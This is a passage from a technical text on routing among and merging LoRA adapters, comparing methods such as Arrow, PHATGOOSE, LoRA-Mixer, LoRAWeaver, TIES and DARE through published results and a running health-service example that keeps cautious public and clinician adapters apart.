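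| User | Available adapters | How the system chooses | If nothing matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Public | Fixed | Public adapter |
| Clinician | Clinicians, records, public | Buttons first, then the text | Base model with a clinical prompt |

Clinicians and the public need different fallbacks. Using no adapter is usually harmless for a clinician, but for the public it would remove the caution that the adapter was trained to add. The public adapter should therefore stay on even when a request is about an unrelated topic, such as the sea.

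Fixing the adapter only stops users from changing the router's decision. The base model still contains the dose information, and a persistent user may get it out even with the public adapter loaded.

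## Choosing adapters for each token and layer

A request such as "write Python code to solve this differential equation" needs both mathematics and programming. If the library has a separate adapter for each, a router that picks only one leaves out either the mathematics or the programming. *MoLoRA* (Shah and Wagle, 2026) uses this example to argue for token-level routing, in which the active adapter can change from one token to the next. The health service would have the same problem if a doctor asked for a record summary followed by a check of the doses in it.

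With request-level routing, one adapter j works on every token, so a weight matrix W turns the token's vector x into Wx + B_jA_jx (leaving out the constant α/r). Token-level routing replaces this with

Wx + Σ_i w_i(x) B_iA_ix

The weights w_i depend on x, so the system recalculates them for every token, and usually for every weight matrix that has adapters. Most of the w_i are zero, because the router keeps only a few adapters at a time.

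The router can use context as well as the token itself, because attention adds information from the preceding text to the token's vector. The vector for "function" therefore differs between a program, a proof and an essay. However, an adapter's matrices are trained together across all the layers, so a router that chooses separately in each layer can combine matrices from different adapters in ways that did not occur in training.

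### Arrow: routing by the adapters' own weights

Ostapenko and colleagues designed Arrow for libraries whose training data is unavailable. It needs only the adapters:

1. For each adapter i and each weight matrix it changes, apply singular value decomposition to the product B_iA_i. Keep the leading input direction v_i, which is the vector of length 1 that the adapter amplifies most.
2. When a token arrives with the vector x, give each adapter the score s_i = |v_i · x|. The absolute value is necessary because v_i and −v_i are equally valid results of the decomposition.
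3. Keep the k adapters with the highest scores, usually two or three.
4. Turn their scores into weights with the softmax function, w_i = exp(s_i) / Σ exp(s_j).
5. Combine the chosen adapters with these weights and apply the result to the token.

The first step happens once, in advance. The others happen for every token in every adapted layer.

Two dimensions are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the mathematics adapter has the direction (1, 0) and the programming adapter has (0, 1), and the router keeps both:

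| Token vector | Mathematics score | Programming score | Mathematics weight | Programming weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| (−0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| (8, 6) | 8 | 6 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

For the first token, exp(0.8) is 2.23 and exp(0.6) is 1.82, so the mathematics adapter gets a weight of 2.23 / 4.05, or 0.55. The third token lies entirely along the mathematics direction, but the programming adapter still gets more than a quarter of the weight. The last token points the same way as the first but is ten times as long, so Arrow favours the mathematics adapter much more strongly. Arrow's weights therefore depend on the length of the model's internal vectors as well as their direction.

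Arrow assumes that an adapter responds most strongly to inputs like those it trained on, and Ostapenko and colleagues found that this was generally true. But Arrow uses only the first of an adapter's r directions and ignores how much the adapter amplifies it. SpectR, a later method, scores each adapter by the size of its whole output for the token.

Arrow did best with a large library of narrow adapters. With 256 single-task adapters on Phi-2, Arrow's gain over equal weights was twice that of a classifier that chose weights once per request. On Mistral-7B, Arrow raised the average from 61.9 to 64.4. With the ten adapters from model-based clustering, Arrow made little difference and the classifier did worse than equal weights. Ostapenko and colleagues conclude that routing matters less in small libraries, but unlike the health service's adapters, their ten were not meant to behave in opposite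 ways.

Later comparisons were less favourable for these methods. On the 48-adapter test in *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations*, Arrow and SpectR did worse than LoRAuter, which chooses once per request. The researchers suggest that adapters' weights may not carry enough information for routing. Back and colleagues trained 15 adapters, each on one scientific paper. Choosing among them by text similarity lost so much accuracy that it could do worse than a single adapter trained on all the papers. Neither Arrow, SpectR nor LAG, a third token-level method, consistently closed the gap to perfect routing.

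Arrow's scoring work grows with the number of adapters times the number of layers, but it is small for most libraries. A Llama-2-7B adapter on the query and value matrices covers 64 matrices, each with 4,096 inputs. Scoring 48 such adapters takes about 12.6 million multiplications per token, or 0.2% of the model's own computation. For the 1,567 public adapters that LoRAuter used, the share would be about 6%. Blending adapters also has a theoretical limit, which applies to both Arrow and permanent merging.

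### PHATGOOSE: a small gate for each adapter

An adapter's weights may be a poor guide to when it is useful. Muqeeth, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Route Among Specialized Experts for Zero-Shot Generalization*, train this information separately. Their method, PHATGOOSE, first trains an adapter in the ordinary way and freezes it. It then adds a gate vector g in front of each pair of LoRA matrices, so that the layer's output becomes

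Wx + σ(g · x) BAx

σ is again the logistic function. Training starts with g at zero, which sets the adapter to half strength, and changes only g for 100 steps on the adapter's own data, a tenth of the number used to train the adapter. The gate learns which token vectors the adapter improves.

At inference, the router collects the gates of all the adapters. It rescales each gate and each token vector to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, takes their dot products, keeps the two highest and applies softmax to them. The rescaling matters because the gates were trained separately, so nothing in training made their scores comparable.

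Muqeeth and colleagues tested the method on a T5 model with 3 billion weights, using one library of 36 adapters and another of 166. None of the tests had a matching adapter. The scores are average accuracy in per cent:

| Method | 36 adapters: T0 tests | 36 adapters: BIG-bench Hard | 36 adapters: BIG-bench Lite | 166 adapters: BIG-bench Hard | 166 adapters: BIG-bench Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
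| One adapter per request, by text similarity | 50.0 | 30.9 | 33.6 | 31.4 | 33.1 |
| Equal average of all adapters | 45.4 | 35.3 | 36.0 | 34.6 | 34.0 |
| Arrow | 55.1 | 33.6 | 34.5 | 30.6 | 29.6 |
| Average token vector instead of a trained gate | 50.2 | 33.8 | 35.8 | 33.5 | 34.0 |
| PHATGOOSE | 56.9 | 34.9 | 37.3 | 35.6 | 35.2 |
| Best single adapter for each dataset | 57.2 | 42.2 | 43.5 | 45.5 | 46.5 |

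In every column, PHATGOOSE beat both request-level retrieval, by 2.1 to 6.9 points, and the version without trained gates, so training the gates improved the results. On the first three tests, its separately trained adapters matched or exceeded a single model trained on all 36 datasets together, which scored 51.6, 34.9 and 36.6. The plain average of all the adapters did slightly better than PHATGOOSE on BIG-bench Hard with the smaller library.

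Using a larger library did not consistently improve scores. Moving from 36 to 166 adapters raised PHATGOOSE's score by 0.7 points on one test and lowered it by 2.1 on the other, while Arrow's score fell on both. The last row shows the score from picking the best adapter for each dataset after seeing the results, which no real router can do. That score rose by about 3 points on both tests, so the larger library did contain better adapters, but the routers didn't select them. Muqeeth and colleagues noticed that scores tended to rise on reasoning tasks and fall on tasks that depended on particular knowledge, perhaps because few adapters in a large library hold any given fact.

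### LoRA-Mixer: one router trained over all the adapters

Arrow and PHATGOOSE prepare each adapter separately. A third approach trains one router on examples from all the tasks, so that it learns to tell the adapters apart. *LoRA-Mixer* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) does this for adapters on attention's projection matrices, where they can change which earlier information a token takes in. The router picks three adapters for each token. It needs about 2,000 mixed examples, and training it took 1.74 hours on one graphics processor, after 8.86 hours of training for the adapters.

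The abstract reports gains of 3.79, 2.90 and 3.95 points on tests of mathematics, grammar and science. These figures equal LoRA-Mixer's lead over PHATGOOSE with the same adapters. In that comparison, PHATGOOSE did worse than the unadapted Llama-3-8B on four of five tests, so it was a weak competitor. A more useful comparison is with the adapter trained for each task, since that is what a perfect request-level router would choose:

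| Test on Llama-3-8B | No adapter | Matching adapter | LoRA-Mixer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 78.47 | 81.09 | 81.55 |
| Grammar (CoLA) | 79.14 | 81.50 | 82.22 |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 93.12 | 95.30 | 95.41 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 57.92 | 65.14 | 65.53 |
| Easier science questions (ARC-E) | 88.45 | 89.59 | 89.88 |
| Harder science questions (ARC-C) | 78.65 | 82.15 | 83.24 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 52.44 | 55.61 | 57.32 |

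LoRA-Mixer's lead over the matching adapter ranges from 0.1 to 1.7 points, but on GSM8K with Mistral-7B it scored slightly lower, at 46.48 against 46.67. Part of the gain may come from additional training, because the second stage adjusts the adapters a little while training the router. In a separate test that kept five downloaded adapters frozen and trained only the router, LoRA-Mixer beat the matching adapter by 0.6 to 1.8 points on four tasks and scored 0.8 points lower on the fifth.

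None of these tests mixes two kinds of work in one request. Li and colleagues therefore had another model write 200 questions combining medicine with mathematics and 200 combining mathematics with programming. LoRA-Mixer scored 73.41% and 63.46%. The next best router, MixLoRA, scored 72.74% and 63.10%, a difference of about one question in each set. The comparison did not include a model with a single adapter used throughout, so it does not show whether changing adapters within an answer helps with mixed requests, which it is meant for.

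### MoLoRA: routing tokens among separately trained adapters

Shah and Wagle trained four rank-32 adapters for Qwen3-1.7B by reinforcement learning, covering different kinds of mathematical, logical and scientific reasoning. Their router is a small two-layer network that uses a token's vector to score each adapter. With the router and adapters, Qwen3-1.7B beat Qwen3-8B, which is 4.7 times as large, by 14% on GSM8K, 8% on a harder mathematics test, 2.5% on BIG-bench Hard and 2.1% on graduate-level science questions.

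This is a strong result for specialised training, but it gives little evidence that token-level routing helps. The learned router only matched the scores that Shah and Wagle got by assigning the best adapter to each subject by hand, so choosing the right adapter once per request would have done as well on these tests. The larger model also had none of the extra training, and the tests did not include a single adapter trained on all four subjects.

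In a second experiment, a router learned to tell kinds of text apart. After training on labelled examples of code, mathematics, creative writing and technical prose, it sent between 96.6% and 99.2% of tokens to the intended adapter. In a line of Python that defines a function for numerical integration, it sent the definition to the code adapter, "Numerical" to the mathematics adapter and "integration" to the technical writing adapter. Shah and Wagle did not measure whether splitting a line in this way produces better code.

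Their one direct test against a single adapter used artificial data in which each of three types of token needed a different transformation:

| Routing | Loss on training data | Loss on new data |
|---|---|---|
| One adapter for all tokens | 3.008 | 3.435 |
| Learned routing, four adapters | 2.861 | 3.555 |
| Correct type given in advance | 2.588 | 3.819 |

More specialised routing fitted the training data better but new data worse, even when the routing was correct. This is probably overfitting, since each adapter learns from fewer tokens. The test was small and synthetic, but the result is a reason to judge a token-level router only on examples it has not trained on.

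Token-level routing has a clearer use in models that produce text and images in one sequence. Some of these models number their text and image tokens in separate ranges, so the router can always pick the right adapter by checking which range a token's number falls in.

### LoRAWeaver: a choice for each layer, held for the whole request

The adapter can vary between layers without varying between tokens. LoRAWeaver, the router that D Souza and colleagues tested on the BIG-Bench Hard tasks, works this way:

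1. In advance, take 20 examples from each adapter's training data and average the vectors that enter each adapted matrix. Pass the average through the adapter and store the direction of the output as a prototype.
2. When a request arrives, average the vectors of all its tokens at the same point in the model.
3. Pass this average through every adapter and calculate the cosine similarity between each output and that adapter's prototype.
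4. Keep the three most similar adapters, turn their similarities into weights with softmax, and use the same weights for every token until the answer ends.

The main test used 48 adapters for Llama 2, first with each task's own adapter available and then with it withheld. The figures are averages over several kinds of score:

| Router | Choice made for | Available, 7B | Available, 13B | Withheld, 7B | Withheld, 13B |
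|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRARetriever | Each request | 52.1 | 54.6 | 46.0 | 47.0 |
| SpectR | Each token and layer | 48.2 | 46.7 | 46.9 | 44.2 |
| LoRAWeaver | Each request and layer | 50.2 | 56.9 | 47.7 | 54.5 |
| Matching adapter | Fixed | 58.2 | 62.7 | – | – |

LoRAWeaver beat the token-level router in all four settings, although this may have more to do with how the two methods score adapters. When D Souza and colleagues scored adapters by the size of their output instead of direction, which is close to what SpectR does, LoRAWeaver's score on the 7B model fell by 13.3 points. Choosing adapters separately for each layer did help. Performance was lowest when all layers shared one set of adapters, and it rose as more layers got their own. On one science test, the layer-by-layer mixture scored 70% and the matching adapter 66%, a difference of about two answers given that each task had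 about 50 questions.

Another experiment comes closer to the equation-solving request. D Souza and colleagues trained four adapters for Llama-3.1-8B, one each for Chinese, Spanish, Russian and mathematics, and tested them on school mathematics problems written in the three languages. Each problem plausibly needs two of the adapters. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

| Router | Choice made for | Chinese | Spanish | Russian |
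|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adapter | – | 32.4 | 44.0 | 15.6 |
| SpectR | Each token and layer | 43.2 | 45.6 | 48.0 |
| AdapterSoup | Each request | 53.2 | 58.8 | 56.8 |
| LoGo, entropy version | Each request | 58.8 | 67.6 | 66.4 |
| LoRAWeaver | Each request and layer | 64.0 | 71.6 | 66.4 |

All three routers that chose once per request did better than the one that chose for every token. On the older Llama-2-7B the order was less clear, and SpectR was best in Russian. The experiment did not test the mathematics adapter on its own, so some of the gain may not have required a second adapter. Still, a request that needs two skills doesn't always need token-level routing, because a fixed blend of two adapters can be enough when both skills are relevant throughout the answer.

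### What finer routing costs

The methods differ in how much data and training they need:

| Method | What it needs besides the adapters | When a new adapter joins the library |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow | Nothing | Decompose its weights |
| LoRAWeaver | About 20 training examples per adapter | Calculate its prototypes |
| PHATGOOSE | Each adapter's training data and 100 training steps | Train its gate |
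| LoRA-Mixer | About 2,000 examples from all the tasks | Retrain the router |
| MoLoRA | Training examples for the router | Retrain the router |

Shah and Wagle's router has one output per adapter, so it must be extended and retrained before it can select a new one, although they write that a new capability requires only training and loading another adapter. PHATGOOSE can't be used with most downloaded adapters, because they rarely come with their training data. LoRAWeaver's prototypes could reveal private information, because an average over 20 patient records still contains some information about those records. D Souza and colleagues warn about this and suggest adding noise or requiring a minimum number of examples.

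The effect on speed depends on the software. LoRA-Mixer took 0.574 seconds to produce a short answer, 30% longer than the base model's 0.441 seconds. Shah and Wagle timed the adapter calculation alone and found that routing each token to one adapter took 12 times as long as using a single adapter throughout, and routing to two took 28 times as long. The effect on a whole model is much smaller because the base model does most of the computation. LoRAWeaver does its extra work before the answer begins, which takes about 0.29 seconds for 48 adapters.

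**Weak specialisation.** Routers trained in the manner of mixture-of-experts models usually have a penalty against overusing any one expert. A common form is

L_balance = Σ_i p̄_i²

where p̄_i is the average weight that adapter i receives. With three adapters the penalty is lowest, at 0.33, when each gets a third. If 90% of the training requests are public enquiries and the router correctly gives the public adapter 90% of the weight, the penalty is 0.82. Training therefore pushes it towards sending public enquiries to the other two adapters. When the adapters train at the same time, they also start to learn from each other's examples, and the differences between them fade.

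Li and colleagues found that a router trained with the usual penalty spread its weight evenly across adapters whatever the input. To concentrate the weight on fewer adapters, they added a term based on the entropy of each token's weights, which is high when the weights are spread out. This raised the average score from 77.29 to 79.26 with 2,000 training examples, but with 4,000 it did slightly worse than the usual penalty. The printed formula subtracts the entropy, so minimising it would reward spread-out weights, the opposite of the stated aim. The released code is therefore worth checking before reproducing the method.

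Muqeeth and colleagues also found that training gates after their adapters worked better than training both together. When several adapters are trained jointly, LoRA-Mixer can optionally send every token of an example to the adapter for the example's labelled subject. This keeps the adapters distinct, but tokens can't be routed individually until the adapters are trained.

**Auditing.** With request-level routing, the log for each answer names one adapter. *Adaptive Minds* presents this as a deliberate trade-off, in which the system gives up the finer optimisation of a learned gate for a discrete, named action each time it uses an adapter. If the router instead chooses for every token at each of 64 adapted matrices, a 300-token answer involves 19,200 decisions. A developer can store them all, but they may not explain much. On one PHATGOOSE test, the router almost never used the best adapter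 for the task and still scored 10% higher than that adapter. Across all the tests, how closely the router's choices matched the best single choice had almost no relation to its accuracy (the correlation between distance and performance was −0.2).

Choosing adapters for each token and layer makes errors harder to trace. If a patient receives a badly worded answer from one adapter, the developer can send the same question to that adapter again and look for the cause in its training data. But if the answer came from thousands of blends of adapters, changing one word of the question may change many of those blends, and no single adapter caused the error.

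### When a behaviour has to last the whole answer

The experiments with these routers measured task accuracy. They did not test whether an answer stayed cautious, kept one tone or refused consistently, so what follows is inferred from how the methods work.

A token-level router gives the most weight to the adapter whose training data most resembles the current token. In an answer for the public about paracetamol, the opening sentences would probably suit the public adapter. Once the answer reaches a medicine's name, a number and "mg", the vectors begin to resemble the clinicians' training data, and the weight may move to the clinicians' adapter where caution matters most. The text of the answer would then determine the adapter, so the login would no longer protect the user.

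Fixed formats pose a similar problem. A record summary needs the same headings in the same order, and the records adapter has to stay active through the clinical details to produce the next heading at the right time, even though the clinicians' adapter handles those details best.

Request-level routing is therefore the better choice for caution, refusal, persona, tone and fixed format. Token-level routing suits skills that differ in subject but not in manner, particularly in a large library where many requests have no matching adapter. If the health service ever needed both, it could use the combined scheme Shah and Wagle describe, which fixes one part of the choice using information about the request, such as the customer's identity, and makes the rest of the choice for each token. The service could set the audience from the login and choose the subject token by token, so that no token in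 a public answer could be routed to a clinicians' adapter. It would need an adapter for every combination of audience and subject, or six adapters for two audiences and three subjects.

Before building that, the service should collect real requests that need two adapters and answer each one three times, once with the better single adapter, once with a fixed blend and once with a token-level router. Staff should check the end of each answer as carefully as the beginning, because a behaviour that fades halfway through can still earn a good average score.

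## Merging adapters into one

Suppose the health service lets patients read summaries of their own records. These summaries need both the fixed headings of the records adapter and the plain wording of the public adapter. Merging combines the two adapters into one fixed update, so these requests need no router. The service can add the merged update to the base model's weights, as it can with any single adapter.

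A merge takes little computation and, in its simplest form, no data. The hard part is keeping both behaviours at a useful strength.

### Sums and averages

The simplest merge is a weighted sum of the updates, also known as task arithmetic:

ΔW = λ₁B₁A₁ + λ₂B₂A₂

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of each adapter (the formula leaves out the constant α/r). Setting both to 1 adds the adapters at full strength, and setting both to 1/2 averages them.

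Averaging weakens each behaviour. If the records adapter responds to an input x and the public adapter ignores it, so that A₂x is zero, their average adds ½B₁A₁x to the layer's output, half of what the records adapter adds alone. In an average of 30 adapters, each keeps a thirtieth of its strength. The visible behaviour may not fade in proportion, because later layers respond nonlinearly, but a heading that the adapter had made only slightly more likely than the alternatives could disappear.

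Adding at full strength avoids this dilution but can overshoot where adapters agree. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates*, list several ways in which merged updates interfere. The last column applies them to the health service:

| Problem | What happens | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | The updates point in partly opposite directions | Plain and technical wording weaken each other |
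| Over-amplification | The updates point in nearly the same direction | Two cautious adapters give too many warnings |
| Sign conflict | One adapter raises a particular weight and the other lowers it | Either adapter may lose a change it needs |
| Shared input directions | Both adapters use the same few directions for different purposes | The name of a medicine sets off both behaviours |
| Activation drift | One adapter changes the vectors that the other receives, even if their weights barely overlap | Headings appear in the wrong place |

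### Why A and B should stay paired

Some methods add the A matrices together and the B matrices together, then multiply the two sums. LoraHub, a widely cited merging method, originally worked this way, according to Liu, Je and colleagues (2026), in *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*. The result is not the sum of the updates:

(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁

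The last two products are cross terms. In an adapter, A picks out features of the input and B turns them into a change in the output. B₁A₂ therefore turns the features that the second adapter picks out into the first adapter's output changes, a pairing that neither adapter learned in training.

A rank-1 example in two dimensions shows the effect. Let the records adapter have A₁ = (1, 0) and the public adapter A₂ = (0, 1), and let each B be the same two numbers written as a column. For the input (1, 0), which only the records adapter should respond to, the four ways of merging give:

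| Merge | Output for (1, 0) |
|---|---|
| Sum of the updates | (1, 0) |
| Average of the updates | (½, 0) |
| Sum of the factors | (1, 1) |
| Average of the factors | (¼, ¼) |

Summing the factors triggers the public adapter's output as strongly as the records adapter's. Averaging them halves both A and B, so it leaves only a quarter of the records adapter's effect. It also adds an equal amount of unwanted output.

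The cross terms also depend on an arbitrary choice of sign in the stored factors. Reversing the sign of every number in both A₁ and B₁ leaves their product unchanged, so the adapter behaves the same, but both cross terms change sign. Two equivalent copies of an adapter can therefore produce different merges. A negative weight also cannot subtract a behaviour in this scheme, because the weight multiplies both factors and B₁A₁ is scaled by λ₁², which is positive.

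Concatenation avoids the problem by placing the B matrices side by side and stacking the A matrices, so that their product is exactly B₁A₁ + B₂A₂. Two rank-16 adapters become one rank-32 adapter.

### LoraHub, TIES and DARE

LoraHub searches for the weights using a few examples of the new task:

1. Pick a set of adapters from the library at random.
2. Give each adapter one weight, starting at zero.
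3. Merge the adapters and measure the loss on the examples.
4. Try other weights with a search algorithm that needs no gradients, and keep the best set.

TIES handles sign conflicts between adapters. It keeps only the largest entries of each update, finds the dominant sign at each position, and averages the entries with that sign. Suppose three adapters change one weight by 0.8, 0.4 and −0.3. The total is positive, so TIES drops the −0.3 and averages the other two to get 0.6, whereas a plain average of all three would give 0.3.

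DARE reduces the number of positions where adapters can interfere with each other. It sets a random share p of each update's entries to zero and divides the rest by 1 − p. With p = 0.9, an entry of 0.02 becomes 0 nine times out of ten and 0.2 otherwise, so its expected value is still 0.02. Two adapters then overlap at only about 1% of positions. The rescaling makes up for the dropped entries, but averaging the adapters afterwards still weakens each one.

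### Recycling public adapters

A more ambitious use of merging is to build a new skill from adapters that other people have published. In February 2026, Liu and colleagues reported the first large test of this idea. They collected 958 adapters for Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct that users had shared publicly on Hugging Face. The adapters had been trained on different data and had ranks from 4 to 512. The 62 test tasks included science questions, mathematics, classifying social media posts and drawing inferences in several languages. Each task came with 100 examples, 80 for tuning and 20 for validation.

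Those 100 examples could also train a new adapter, a comparison that earlier studies had often left out. The researchers therefore trained a rank-64 adapter on the same examples and ran every merging method both with and without it in the pool. Most methods merged 30 adapters, while π-Tuning merged 20. The scores are average accuracy in per cent:

| Method | How it sets the weights | Without the new adapter | With the new adapter |
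|---|---|---|---|
| Equal average | Fixed | 49.6 | 53.6 |
| TIES | Fixed | 46.7 | 46.6 |
| LoraHub | Searches for one weight per adapter | 56.3 | 66.3 |
| AdaMerging | Learns a weight for each adapter in each matrix | 65.2 | 66.9 |
| π-Tuning | Learns weights and trains the adapters further | 66.8 | 66.8 |
| The researchers' own method | As AdaMerging, but starts from the adapters that score best on the task | 65.2 | 67.5 |

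Merging with learned weights greatly improved on the base model's score of 46.7%. But the new adapter alone scored 65.7%, only 1.8 points below the best merge. π-Tuning outperformed the new adapter without including it in the pool, although π-Tuning also adds a blank adapter and trains it on the task.

Merging worked poorly when the adapters were weighted too weakly or too strongly. Averaging the new adapter with the public ones cut its score from 65.7% to 53.6%. Giving every adapter, including the new one, full strength under TIES reduced accuracy to between 6% and 26%, far below the base model's.

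Once the pool included the new adapter, the choice of public adapters hardly mattered. Picking them at random worked about as well as picking those that scored best on the task. When the researchers replaced the public adapters with random numbers of the same typical size, the merge still scored 67.2%. So 1.5 points of the 1.8-point gain over the new adapter did not depend on anything the public adapters had learned.

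Liu and colleagues suspect that the extra matrices act as regularisation, which makes a model less likely to overfit a small dataset. However, the standard regularisation methods they tried reached at most 65.9%. Another possible explanation is that tuning the weights also adjusts the new adapter's strength in each matrix, which could help regardless of what the other adapters contain.

Merging did help consistently when the researchers replaced the public pool with closely related adapters, which they had trained for the other 61 tasks with the same settings. The benefit shrank as they removed the 5, 10, 15 and then 20 most relevant adapters, until the merge did about as well as one with random numbers. A library that an organisation trains for its own related tasks is therefore a better candidate for merging than a collection of downloaded adapters.

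Repeating the experiment with Qwen3-4B and 1,956 public adapters gave a similar result. The best merge scored 68.1%, compared with 66.8% for the new adapter. LoraHub and AdaMerging scored below the new adapter even when they included it in the merge.

Merging had a clearer advantage with only 10 examples per task. The new adapter scored 54.6%, the best merge of public adapters scored 57.8%, and LoraHub with the new adapter included scored 58.7%. This fits the finding of a 2024 workshop paper, *Combining Pre-trained LoRA Modules Improves Few-shot Adaptation of Foundation Models*. But Liu and colleagues list the base model at 57.8% in this comparison and 46.7% in the main one, so it is unclear whether merging from 10 examples beat using no adapter.

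### Facts held in separate adapters

Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that a merged model generally cannot answer questions that need one fact from each of two adapters. An example is the question of where Narik's spouse lives, when one adapter has learned that Narik's spouse is Frosk and the other that Frosk lives in Zint. The paper calls on researchers to pause work on new methods of recycling adapters until they understand when recycling works.

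Their theorem concerns a simplified model with one layer. In such a model, an adapter that changes one fact does two things: it recognises the vector for a particular question, and it replaces the old answer with the new one. The vector for "Where does Narik's spouse live?" partly resembles the questions that both adapters trained on, so both respond. The change in the output is approximately

c₁(Frosk − old spouse) + c₂(Zint − old home)

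where c₁ and c₂ measure the resemblance. The correct change would contain only the second term. The merged model instead gives a mixture of a person and a town, because nothing in the sum passes the first adapter's answer to the second adapter as a question.

Raising the second adapter's weight could make the model answer "Zint" without linking the two facts. If that adapter also stores the town where someone else's spouse lives, it adds the same amount to both towns' scores, so the model has no basis for choosing the one where Narik's spouse lives.

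The argument extends to weighted sums, concatenation with learned weights and Arrow's token-level blending, because they all combine the same two terms and differ only in how they set c₁ and c₂. The argument is less conclusive for real language models because they have many layers, so an early layer could in principle retrieve the spouse and a later one the town.

Chen and colleagues therefore tested six models with between 3 and 70 billion parameters on 100 invented chains, each linking a person to a spouse and the spouse to a town. They trained one adapter for each link, but combining the two with equal weights or with Arrow gave correct answers to at most 9% of the questions that required both links. An adapter trained directly on the answers to those questions scored 100%, but averaging it with the two single-link adapters again diluted its effect, cutting the score to between 2% and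 57%.

A single adapter trained on both sets of facts answered at most 11% of the combined questions, so merging was not the only cause of the failure. Models often fail to connect facts they learned separately, even when the facts are in the same adapter.

What did help was showing both adapters worked examples of the reasoning. These results are for chains of real names with false relationships, and each range covers the six models:

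| Training data for each adapter | Equal weights (%) | Arrow (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One link | 3–8 | 1–9 |
| One link, plus both links and direct combined answers for invented people | 1–7 | 1–12 |
| The same, with the combined answers worked out step by step | 2–15 | 74–95 |
| One link, plus step-by-step answers for other pairs of relationships | 2–8 | 43–92 |

In a step-by-step answer, the model first writes the spouse's name and then where that person lives. Each step answers a question that one of the adapters was trained on. Arrow can favour a different adapter at each step, which probably explains why it improved so much more than equal weights did. The developer has to know in advance what kind of reasoning the adapters will need, so the method no longer works with adapters that somebody else trained.

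Merging adapters trained on individual documents causes similar problems. *Where Should a Document Live* (2026) trained one adapter per document, retrieved five for each question and merged them by averaging, concatenation, TIES or DARE. The four methods scored within about a point of one another on every dataset. The study attributes the failure to combining separately trained adapters at all, whatever the method. *Latent Merger* (2026) proposes a workaround for adapters that a hypernetwork generates from documents. It combines the hypernetwork's internal representations of the documents before generating the weights, on the hypothesis that these representations are easier to combine than finished adapters.

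These results are weak evidence about style adapters. The model needs the spouse's name before it can find the town, but plain wording doesn't depend on any result from the adapter that supplies the headings, and both adapters can influence the same sentence at once.

An experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests that a habit shared by two adapters survives merging. They merged two adapters trained on prose solutions to easier mathematics problems, then tested them on harder ones. Accuracy fell from 68% to 34% on a 7-billion-weight mathematics model but rose from 5% to 10% on a small general model. On a smaller mathematics model, 12% of the original solutions used program code. After merging, every solution was in prose, and the share with calculation errors rose from 29% to 56%.

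### Several behaviours in one answer

*Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues, January 2026) compared merged adapters with two other ways of producing several behaviours at once. A steering token is a trained vector placed after the user's prompt as if it were an extra word. The researchers trained one for each of 15 behaviours that a program can check, such as answering in Spanish, using 50 to 70 words or writing in capitals. They then trained an "and" token on pairs of behaviours to make the model follow both tokens around it.

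For the comparison, they trained a rank-8 adapter for each behaviour from the same data and merged the adapters with DARE. They also tried plain instructions. The table gives the percentage of Qwen3-8B's answers that satisfied every requested behaviour. "Familiar" combinations used only behaviours from the training of the "and" token:

| Method | Two, familiar | Two, new | Three, familiar | Three, new |
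|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged adapters (DARE) | 81.5 | 44.8 | 58.4 | 17.6 |
| Instructions in the prompt | 90.7 | 71.8 | 83.7 | 54.0 |
| Steering tokens without "and" | 81.3 | 62.1 | 59.6 | 33.2 |
| Steering tokens with "and" | 90.9 | 76.9 | 83.1 | 59.5 |
| Steering tokens with "and", plus instructions | 92.2 | 76.3 | 87.9 | 62.9 |

Merging did worse than plain instructions in every column. Steering tokens had an advantage over merging because the "and" token was trained on pairs of behaviours and the merged adapters were not. Without that token, steering did about as well as merging on the familiar combinations.

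Each adapter was trained on a single behaviour, so the split between familiar and new combinations did not apply to the adapters. Their lower scores on new combinations must partly reflect harder requests. For instance, one of the new behaviours was capitalising words as in a title, which conflicts with German capitalisation rules. But on the same requests, scores on pairs fell by 19 points with instructions and 37 with merging.

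Radevski and colleagues describe the merge as a weighted average but don't give the weights or the share of entries that DARE dropped, so dilution may explain some of the loss. They also give no scores for the adapters used one at a time. They tested only behaviours that a program can check, which leaves out tone and caution.

### Where merging has worked

The adapters for the three writing styles in Kunda and colleagues' steering experiments also merged well. The researchers added them at full strength instead of averaging them. A plain sum produced each requested style 78.2% of the time, and a sum with DARE 78.5%. TIES did so only 60.9% of the time, perhaps because it discarded four fifths of each update.

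These figures are averages over requests for one, two or three styles, with each style scored separately. Radevski and colleagues counted an answer as a success only if it met every requirement. If three styles each appeared independently in 78% of answers, all three would appear together in 47%, so the difference in scoring explains part of the gap between the two studies.

Merging can also combine skills. *LoRA Soups* (Prabhakar, Li et al., 2025) trained separate adapters for pairs of skills, such as mathematics and programming, and concatenated them with learned weights. On mathematics word problems, this beat other merging methods by an average of 43% and training on the combined data by 12%. The merged model could solve new problems that required both skills.

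Chen and colleagues object that these problems mostly just changed the numbers in familiar questions. They tested concatenation with learned weights on their own chains of facts, using half the combined questions to learn the weights. It scored 21% on the other half, compared with 3% to 4% for equal weights, Arrow and TIES, making it the best of the four methods but still unreliable. *LoRA Soups* covers only pairs of skills and leaves larger combinations to future work.

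Equal averaging also worked for Ostapenko and colleagues' ten cluster adapters, probably because the adapters had learned many tasks with much in common, and averaging could keep what the adapters shared.

For its patient summaries, the health service should first use the records adapter with an instruction to write plainly. If that fails, it could train a fourth adapter on about a hundred plain summaries under the fixed headings. Training on that many examples was enough to match most merges in Liu and colleagues' tests. Merging the records and public adapters is also worth trying, since the service already has both. It should add the paired updates, try several strengths for each adapter, and count a summary as correct only if it has both the headings and the plain wording. The merged adapter would need its own safety tests, because adapters that are safe separately may not be safe together.

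The service should still keep the public's and clinicians' adapters separate, because merging them could make the model less cautious, just as any other way of blending them could.

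## Switching adapters during a task and the cost of serving many

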